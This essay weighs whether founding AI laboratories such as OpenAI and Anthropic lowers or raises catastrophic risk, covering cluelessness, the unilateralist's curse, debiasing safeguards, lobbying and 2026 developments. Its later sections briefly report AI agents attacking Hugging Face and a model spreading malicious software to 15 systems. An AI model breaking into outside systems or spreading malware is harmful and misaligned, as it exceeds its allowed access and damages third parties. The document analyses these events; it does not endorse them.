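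Both replies were entries in a competition for critiques of cluelessness. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), it attracted 76 essays and Elliott Thornley won first place. *Results* reports that the judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, saw some promise in the winning approaches but had not significantly changed their minds. Their verdict is weak evidence against the critiques, because two of the three had written the best-known recent defences of cluelessness.

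Formal models can account for surprises without listing them. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent gives each act a probability *ξ* of producing an outcome she hasn't imagined, and gives such outcomes a value *v*\*. The act's value is then *ξv*\* plus (1 − *ξ*) times its ordinary expected value. Suppose the founders of the laboratory expect its known effects to lower risk by a net 0.5 points, and there is a 20% chance of a surprise. Founding it lowers the expected risk only if a surprise would add less than 2 points on average, because a 2-point increase would cancel the expected benefit (0.2 × 2 = 0.8 × 0.5).

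*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) derives a similar condition for the precautionary principle, drawing on Grant and Quiggin's 2013 argument about a regulator who must choose between an option whose consequences are well understood and one that depends on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks makes the second option look too good. This is a sensible reason not to start dangerous work that nobody else is doing. It is weaker if several rivals are already racing, because there are then many possible surprises even without the new laboratory. DiGiovanni would add that nobody has a good way to choose *v*\*.

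### One more argument

Nick Bostrom uses the term *crucial consideration* for an idea or argument that would overturn our conclusions about what to do, not just adjust them. In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, he compared it to discovering, while planning a route through a forest, that your compass needle has come loose. He also showed how one such consideration can reverse another, using the example of whether to vote. Voting seems worthwhile because it helps the better candidate. However, one vote almost never decides an election, so the time could be better spent on something else. But a deciding vote would affect millions of people, so perhaps voting is worthwhile after all.

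Arguments about a laboratory can go the same way:

| Consideration added | Effect on risk | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory does work that a careless rival would have done | −2 | −2 |
| Its success makes the other rivals hurry | +3 | +1 |
| Their haste alarms legislators, who pass a law | −2 | −1 |
| The law drives some work to countries with no rules | +1.5 | +0.5 |

The total is positive after the first and third arguments, which supports founding the laboratory, and negative after the second and fourth, and there may be more arguments. People can therefore reach the answer they want by choosing when to stop. If each new argument were equally likely to make the total positive or negative, someone who stopped at the first result they liked would have an 88% chance of finding one within three arguments. Bostrom suggests that people who expect to discover more crucial considerations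 should analyse more before doing anything they can't undo.

### The most optimistic founder

The decision can go wrong even if every founder is honest and stops at a sensible point. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. When any member of a group can act alone, whether the action happens depends on the member who is most optimistic about it.

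In their model, each of *N* people estimates an initiative's true value with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is favourable. The chance that at least one acts therefore grows with *N*, just as the risk of an accident grew with the number of laboratories.

Suppose a laboratory would raise the risk of catastrophe by 1 point. Potential founders estimate its effect with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each will found it if they think it would lower the risk. One person has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking so. With five people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.841⁵ = 57.8%. On average, the most optimistic of the five will think the laboratory would lower the risk by about 0.16 points.

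The paper proposes three kinds of remedy. The founders can share their evidence and discuss it. They can each become more cautious, because someone about to act alone has probably overestimated the benefits, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated the prize's value. Or they can defer to a group decision, such as a vote. The table compares some of these remedies with acting separately, and also shows what happens if the laboratory would actually *lower* the risk by 1 point.

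| How five potential founders decide | Chance of founding a harmful laboratory | Chance of founding a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 57.8% | over 99.9% |
| Each acts only if they expect a reduction of at least 0.825 points | 15.9% | 98.5% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| They average their estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |

All the remedies prevent many harmful foundings and block few beneficial ones, but they work this well only because the errors are independent. If all five had read the same mistaken report and made exactly the same error, they would all act or all hold back, and the curse would disappear. The chance of founding the harmful laboratory would then be 15.9%, and neither voting nor averaging would lower it.

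The curse also works in reverse when anyone can block a project. If each of five officials has a veto and makes the same kind of errors, there is a 57.8% chance that at least one will stop the beneficial laboratory. Bostrom and his co-authors admit that history doesn't clearly support deferring to the group, because much of what we now regard as progress began with people whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. They add that we may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones.

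### Buterin's test

Founders often want to go ahead, so their estimates can be biased as well as randomly wrong. Suppose each of the five underestimates the danger by an extra half point. The chance that at least one of them founds the harmful laboratory rises from 57.8% to 84%, and even a majority vote would approve it 17% of the time, up from 3%.

In *Galaxy brain resistance*, Vitalik Buterin proposes testing this kind of reasoning by asking how hard it would be to misuse it to justify whatever one had already decided to do for other reasons. A style of argument that can justify anything doesn't support any particular conclusion. He compares the test to falsifiability in science.

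One style of argument that does badly is that good people should gather as much money and influence as they can now, so that they can do good with it later. Someone who wants power for its own sake would say the same thing and behave the same way until the time came to use it. Supporters may therefore learn which kind of person they backed only when it is too late to stop that person.

Another convenient argument is that one can do more good from within. An employee of a harmful organisation says that they are improving it and that a replacement would not. Few outsiders can check this, and the employee's daily work may be much like everyone else's. Both someone who prevents a disaster and someone who merely likes the job could make the same argument.

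A convenient argument may still be sound. Oskar Schindler, for example, did more good from within. Buterin's test is a way to judge how much we should learn from hearing an argument, not whether its conclusion is true. Suppose half of all such laboratories lower the risk, and that 95% of their founders say they are doing good from within, as do 90% of the founders of laboratories that raise it. Hearing a founder say this should raise our confidence that the laboratory lowers the risk only from 50% to 51%. More specific evidence could raise it much further. If 60% of the beneficial laboratories could name a dangerous project they had cancelled even though doing so hurt them, and only 10% of the harmful ones could, a documented example would raise our confidence from 50% to 86%.

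Critics can also make convenient arguments. Refusing to join a dangerous field lets people feel innocent, whatever happens next. Appealing to cluelessness is also suspect if people mention unknown effects only when the known ones are unwelcome. A donor who cites unknown effects as a reason not to give to a laboratory should worry just as much about the unknown effects of keeping the money.

### Safeguards

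Buterin recommends two defences: holding firm moral principles that clever arguments can't override, and avoiding incentives that distort one's thinking. He advises people who want to make AI safer not to work for a company that is speeding up progress on the most advanced fully autonomous AI.

Fixed rules are useful because people can follow them without estimating net impact. A laboratory that never deceives regulators doesn't have to work out whether a particular lie would make the world safer. But a rule will sometimes forbid the better act, and a rule that its makers can repeal at will offers little protection. Some evidence suggests that binding oneself helps. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage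 points more likely to pass a surprise test after a year than those who didn't, although only 11% had accepted it. But those smokers wanted to quit and feared temptation, whereas founders who break a rule may sincerely believe that it has become harmful.

*Stating in advance what would change one's mind* makes it harder to reinterpret bad news. Founders might write down that they will stop the dangerous work if two rivals shorten their safety tests within a year of the laboratory's opening. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 trials did. Other things changed over the same period, so registration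 may not explain the whole difference.

Writing out the case against one's own position may also help. Linda Babcock and colleagues (1997) had pairs of people negotiate over a lawsuit. When the negotiators first listed the weaknesses in their own side's case, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

*Removing financial interest* deals with one cause of the bias directly. In an earlier experiment by Babcock and colleagues (1995), 28% of pairs failed to settle if they learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, compared with 6% if they learned it afterwards. This suggests founders should get risk estimates from people who don't yet have a stake in the answer, since selling the stake later may not undo its influence. Employees' shares in AI companies raise the same concern. Disclosing an interest without removing it can backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein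 and Don Moore (2005) paid advisers more if the people they advised overestimated the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who had to disclose this gave higher figures, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Money is also only one kind of interest, since a founder with no shares may still want to be important.

Outside judges can correct for a founder's wishful thinking, provided the founder doesn't choose or pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

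This is the strongest result because the researchers assigned factories at random and measured real behaviour over a long period. But the researchers could check an auditor's report by measuring the same chimney again, and nobody can measure a laboratory's net impact that way. Outside judges would be more useful for checking things that leave a record, such as whether rivals shortened their tests and whether the laboratory then stopped work as it promised.

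## The dispute over founding OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the leading developers of advanced AI. Their founders said they wanted the technology to turn out better than it otherwise would, but critics who share the founders' fears about AI have argued that the companies made it more dangerous. The two sides accept many of the same facts but disagree, mostly about what would have happened without the companies and how far the companies' promises can be trusted.

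### Why the founders started the two companies

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders said they wanted to develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, free from pressure to make money for investors. They thought it would be important to have a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. Google's DeepMind was the leader at the time. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

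In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, made its biggest grant so far, to OpenAI, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Ben Hoffman responded with a post called *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that if OpenAI and DeepMind were doing research that could lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), OpenAI had removed DeepMind's lead. Without OpenAI, DeepMind could have stopped to check its work, because nobody was close behind. By publishing its results, OpenAI would also help other competitors catch up, including less careful ones. Hoffman thought it more likely that the research would not lead to superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI was drawing money, attention and talent away from groups that worked directly on the long-term problem. The grant to OpenAI was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants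 to four such groups combined.

OpenAI's later models make the arms race look like the more relevant worry. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models in 2020. ChatGPT then alarmed Google's leaders so much that they merged DeepMind with their other main AI group. Hoffman feared roughly this reaction, although OpenAI became far less open than he had expected.

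The best defence of the founding is that DeepMind might have lost its lead anyway, or that its keeping the lead might not have been safe. A single laboratory owned by one of the world's largest companies would have had no competitor to expose its mistakes or limit its power. Hoffman's argument depends on DeepMind using its lead to be careful, and nobody can now know whether it would have.

In 2021 researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the founders believed the danger from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. They hoped to lower the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist" by publishing safety techniques, setting an example and telling the public about the risks. Anthropic gave a narrower reason in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, which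 said that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety researchers need an institution that has such models. Hao adds that the founders distrusted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted more control over how AI developed.

### Which world without Anthropic?

Amodei's claim is about Anthropic's net impact compared with a world without it, but it leaves open what Anthropic's founders and staff would be doing in that world. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, there would have been one fewer leading company, and OpenAI would have kept some of its best model-builders and some of the people most willing to argue with its management about safety. If they had gone to universities and non-profits instead, progress might have been slower, but the remaining companies might have cared less about catastrophe.

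Joe Carlsmith tried this comparison in November 2025, when he explained why he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He felt worse about the world without Anthropic, and concluded that the company does more good than harm in expectation. His main reason is that a leading AI company can do some valuable work better than outsiders can, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do it. He thinks this outweighs the company's part in worsening the race, but he is less sure than he would like to be. He also warns that the comparison can mislead, because it requires imagining what all of Anthropic's safety-minded staff would otherwise be doing.

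Carlsmith thinks the technology these companies are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause such a disaster or play an important part in it. This is compatible with his favourable verdict, because if the risk were 20% with Anthropic and 21% without it, Anthropic would have lowered the risk by one percentage point even if its own AI went on to cause the catastrophe. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it anyway, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try.

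Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, is more confident. In July of that year he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that critics wrongly assume AI companies all wish they could slow down. He thinks too many of them don't, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind taking them. In his view, these companies would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to hire people who want to win. Even if everyone who shares his fears left the industry, he expects it would slow down only slightly. He would welcome the slowdown in itself, but thinks the overall result would be bad. In the replacement formula, he believes that *s* is close to 1 and *h* is greater than 1.

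Karnofsky describes what would happen if Anthropic withdrew now, but critics have evidence that replacement was much slower a few years earlier. Hao reports that after GPT-3, a senior Google researcher proposed combining the company's computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders refused until ChatGPT appeared. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such an expensive and poorly defined project. Google and DeepMind did train large language models in those years, so *s* was not zero, but their caution suggests that it was well below 1.

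However, GPT-3 came out in 2020, before Anthropic existed. Hao's evidence therefore counts more against OpenAI, and what Anthropic's founders did there, than against the founding of Anthropic. It also complicates Karnofsky's argument, since rivals are so ready to replace Anthropic today partly because of methods its founders helped develop. Founding Anthropic could have raised the risk even if closing it now would raise the risk further.

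### Whether the founders sped up dangerous work

One critic calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" who sped up AI development while giving safety as the reason. In January 2020 several of them published research on *scaling laws*, which describe how language models improve as their size, training data and computing power increase. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, when a few dozen were enough for what researchers considered a large model. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it could use its lead to make them safe. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 before the end of 2020.

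Anthropic's record on holding back AI capabilities is mixed. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT set off a boom, but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. In 2023 it said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than any existing model. Some employees have said that holding back was a general aim at the time and never an explicit commitment.

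Defenders of OpenAI's early work argued that if researchers had gone slowly while computer chips kept improving, someone could later have built much larger models suddenly, leaving society no time to adapt. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, judged in hindsight that this danger was real. He guessed that avoiding it did more good than all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Critics reply that demand from companies like OpenAI led manufacturers to produce more chips.

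Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well. If he is right, any time the world has lost because of Anthropic's competition was valuable too. Suppose Anthropic's research and example lower the risk by two percentage points, and each lost year of preparation adds three. Anthropic then lowers the risk overall only if it has brought powerful AI forward by less than eight months.

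Amodei can reply that a year's delay would be more useful now than it would have been then. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* reports his view that the models of 2023 were too limited for serious study of problems such as deception or loss of control. A delay then would have given researchers another year with models they could learn little from. This is a fair point about technical research, but less so about legislation and public debate, because legislators and the public could have used the time even with weaker models. This reply also means that the speed of work in 2026 matters more than the old argument over GPT-3.

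The recent evidence on speed favours the critics. METR studied Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that METR also thinks the pace could increase further by default, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he didn't list which. He said Anthropic had removed details of what was driving the speed-up, partly because publishing them might show others how to go faster. Removing them protects against that risk but makes METR's work harder to check. The finding concerns Anthropic's own speed, not how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals.

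Amodei admits that a company in the lead accelerates the field, but says it also has more power to pull the others towards better practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also draws others into a race towards superintelligence, which is a bad trade-off if even the best current practices are inadequate. He points out that even on Amodei's account, a company can set an example from second place. Someone could therefore be glad that Anthropic exists and still want it to stop trying to lead.

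### Practices that rivals copied

Defenders need to show that Anthropic's example changes what its rivals do. Amodei describes one way it might. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates may cite a practice only to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily tell how often the method works.

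The spread of safety policies is better documented. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which described the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That order suggests that the other companies imitated Anthropic, but the non-profit now called METR was promoting the same idea, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. Some similar policies would probably have appeared without Anthropic, though perhaps later or in a weaker form.

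Karnofsky puts most hope in measures that make AI safer without making a company fall behind in the race, because competitors are more likely to adopt them. He compares this with the campaign to persuade food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Companies made pledges quickly because they disliked protests and the change was cheap. He estimates that they have kept perhaps half of those pledges, or somewhat more, and considers the campaign a great success. The comparison is less encouraging for catastrophic risk, because one careless AI company might be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas many hens benefit even if only half the farms improve.

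A more recent test is Amodei's September 2026 pledge, which committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they would have desks and company computers and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports, but not findings that merely made it look bad. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

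On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting without being forced to, but argues that the arrangement gives the assessors less access than Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

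OpenAI therefore seems to have adopted a weaker version of Anthropic's practice, but it is unclear how much credit Anthropic deserves. OpenAI might have brought in outside assessors anyway. Altman said that the need to slow down had been a main topic at the company for weeks, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

### Influence on law

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophe. Anthropic asked for changes. In particular, it opposed letting the state sue a company before a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. By one critic's count, legislators accepted five of its requests fully and three partly, and rejected one. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but never formally endorsed it. The governor vetoed the bill.

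Anthropic later supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI companies to be more open about their safety work, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. Amodei has since said that transparency is no longer enough. He wants qualified outsiders to test models for the most serious dangers, and a government agency with the power to block models that fail. In November he also proposed legal limits on how fast AI companies may automate their own research.

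Critics say Anthropic praises regulation in general but weakens particular bills. They note that Jack Clark, its policy chief, warned that New York's bill could hurt smaller companies, although the bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power. Defenders can reply that Anthropic argued in 2024 that safety practices were too new to write into law, and has asked for stronger rules as the dangers have become clearer.

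The effect on risk depends on how much Anthropic changes both a law's strength and its chance of passing. Suppose a strong law would lower the risk by two points and has a 30% chance of passing. Its expected benefit is 0.6 points. Suppose Anthropic then gets the law weakened until it would lower the risk by only one point, and supports the weaker version. If that version has a 40% chance of passing, its expected benefit is only 0.4 points, and Anthropic has made things worse. It would have to raise the chance above 60% to make things better. Nobody has reliable figures like these for any of the real bills.

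### People and money drawn from elsewhere

Hoffman's worry about diverted talent now applies to Anthropic too. Carlsmith thinks it may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety. They may start to think alike or hesitate to criticise the company, and a large part of the field would suffer if Anthropic failed. He sees some benefit in having so many colleagues with the same concerns, but admits that his joining makes the concentration worse. Karnofsky doesn't think everyone who wants to work on AI safety should join Anthropic, and says non-profits can be neutral in a way that companies can't.

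Suppose that of every 100 safety researchers Anthropic hires, 60 would otherwise have worked on safety at other AI companies, 30 at independent institutes and 10 outside the field. Anthropic then adds only 10 people to the field. The 30 may do better research because they have access to the newest models, but the public loses 30 independent critics and testers. The other companies also have 60 fewer people arguing for caution. OpenAI similarly lost several of its most safety-minded leaders at once when they left to found Anthropic.

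Some evidence bears on whether staff feel free to criticise Anthropic. The company used to ask some departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it. After an outsider revealed this in 2024, it said it was removing such terms and would not enforce them. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned that the industry was gambling with people's lives. So at least one employee felt able to speak out, but he had to leave first to be fully independent, and nobody knows how many others have kept quiet.

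### Employees' shares as a source of bias

Much of the favourable evidence about Anthropic comes from people who own part of it. Carlsmith accepted shares when he joined, and a reader objected that people who judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose large sums by deciding it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest is real and greatest for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. He kept the shares because he valued the money, for donations and for himself and his family, but said he might give them up later.

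Another employee said that he hardly ever thinks about the value of his shares when he argues for something that would cost Anthropic money. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The negotiation experiments by Babcock and colleagues support the reader's point. Even an employee who plans to give the money away has a reason to hope that fast progress is safe, because more valuable shares can pay for more good work. The company also matches some employees' donations, by as much as three to one for early staff, which makes the shares even more valuable to those who plan to donate.

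Karnofsky has an unusually strong conflict of interest because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He mentioned it before defending the company and said that people would rightly doubt his neutrality wherever he worked. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Employees can now see each day how a decision affects the value of their shares.

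One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's move suggested that having friends and colleagues who all believe in a company distorts judgement more than owning shares in it does. The same applies to critics if most of their friends oppose the companies. It makes sense to give less weight to anyone's overall verdict and more to claims that the other side could check.

### Anthropic's promises and conduct in 2026

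Many of the benefits defenders expect from Anthropic depend on what it does in the future, such as sounding the alarm at the right moment or stopping when its models become too dangerous. Carlsmith is wary of relying on Anthropic to do such things if they would cripple its business. He thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Its conduct in 2026 offers some evidence about whether it can be relied on.

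In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new version it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic dropped the promise just as it was becoming harder to keep. Defenders can say that the promise was never a good one, because pausing alone might only let less careful companies get ahead. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, had said in 2025 that whether to pause in an uncertain case should depend on what the pause would achieve. That may be the better policy for a company with perfect judgement, but outsiders can't hold Anthropic to it as easily. Ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI had allowed itself to relax its own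 requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so competitors may be lowering Anthropic's standards as well as raising their own to match.

In July Anthropic disclosed the break-ins at three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that they dated back to April, and that one model had released malicious software that ran on 15 systems. The break-ins count against the assumption that Anthropic's own work is safe, which defenders need to argue that it is better for Anthropic to lead than for a rival to. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing them, since informing the world about dangerous behaviour is one of the benefits that Carlsmith and Karnofsky hope for. But it did so two weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, when a company had more reason than usual to search its records and publish what it found.

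The September essay drew a different complaint from Infobae, which observed that the only thing Anthropic had promised to do alone was let others inspect it, while any slowdown depended on agreements with competitors and governments. Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei announced that it would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News reports that he said no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when it had good reason to avoid bad news for investors.

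The delay is the best recent evidence that Anthropic will give up some speed without waiting for its competitors to do the same. It is still a small sacrifice. Smaller research projects continued in the meantime, and if Anthropic works at twice last year's pace for the other 46 weeks of a year, it will make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old pace. Whether the delay lowers the risk also depends on Anthropic's rivals. If Karnofsky is right, they will use the six weeks to catch up. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, which is at least more sympathetic than the reaction Karnofsky predicted. But a proposal requires little sacrifice, so a matching delay would be much stronger evidence.

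Some critics now object to the direction Anthropic is taking, regardless of its speed. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reports that they accuse it of "Handoverism", a plan to build AIs so powerful that people would end up handing control to them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has no real plan, and says Amodei has replied to the accusation at length. If the critics are right, Anthropic could keep every promise it has made and still help cause the kind of catastrophe it was founded to prevent.

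### What each side needs to show

Nobody has measured the companies' net effect on catastrophic risk, and the evidence so far is compatible with either an increase or a decrease. For each point in dispute, the table lists a premise that each side needs and an observation that would count against that premise.

| Point of dispute | Premise | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding OpenAI: critics | DeepMind would have used its lead to be careful | Records show that DeepMind was already cutting safety work to go faster before OpenAI became a serious rival |
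| Founding OpenAI: defenders | Others would soon have built similar models, or DeepMind's lead was itself dangerous | Records show that Google had no plans to hurry and had strong safeguards in place |
| Baseline: critics | Without Anthropic, its staff would have slowed the field or made it safer from elsewhere | Most people who leave Anthropic go to less careful companies and build models there |
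| Baseline: defenders | Rivals would quickly replace Anthropic and be more dangerous | Rivals slow down when Anthropic does, or prove equally safe in independent tests |
| Acceleration: critics | Anthropic's competition costs the world valuable time | Rivals' internal plans show that its releases did not change their schedules |
| Acceleration: defenders | Any lost time matters less than what Anthropic learns and shares | Rivals shorten their safety tests in response to its releases |
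| Copied practices: critics | Rivals copy little of value, or would have adopted it anyway | Rivals adopt a costly practice soon after Anthropic does, and say that its example was the reason |
| Copied practices: defenders | Rivals adopt Anthropic's safeguards in a form that works | Embedded evaluators at other companies never get the access they need |
| Law: critics | Anthropic's lobbying weakens laws more than it helps them to pass | It supports a law with independent testing and the power to block its own models |
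| Law: defenders | Its support makes effective laws more likely | It opposes bills that contain the powers Amodei has asked for |
| Talent: critics | Its staff would do more to reduce risk elsewhere | Independent groups keep growing, and their work depends on research that only Anthropic could do |
| Talent: defenders | Its staff can influence the company when safety is expensive | Its safety staff object to a release and the company goes ahead without answering them |
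| Promises: critics | Anthropic will give up its commitments when they become costly | It extends a delay while its rivals overtake it |
| Promises: defenders | Anthropic will stop if its models become too dangerous | Its own evaluators report that the safeguards are inadequate and it carries on |
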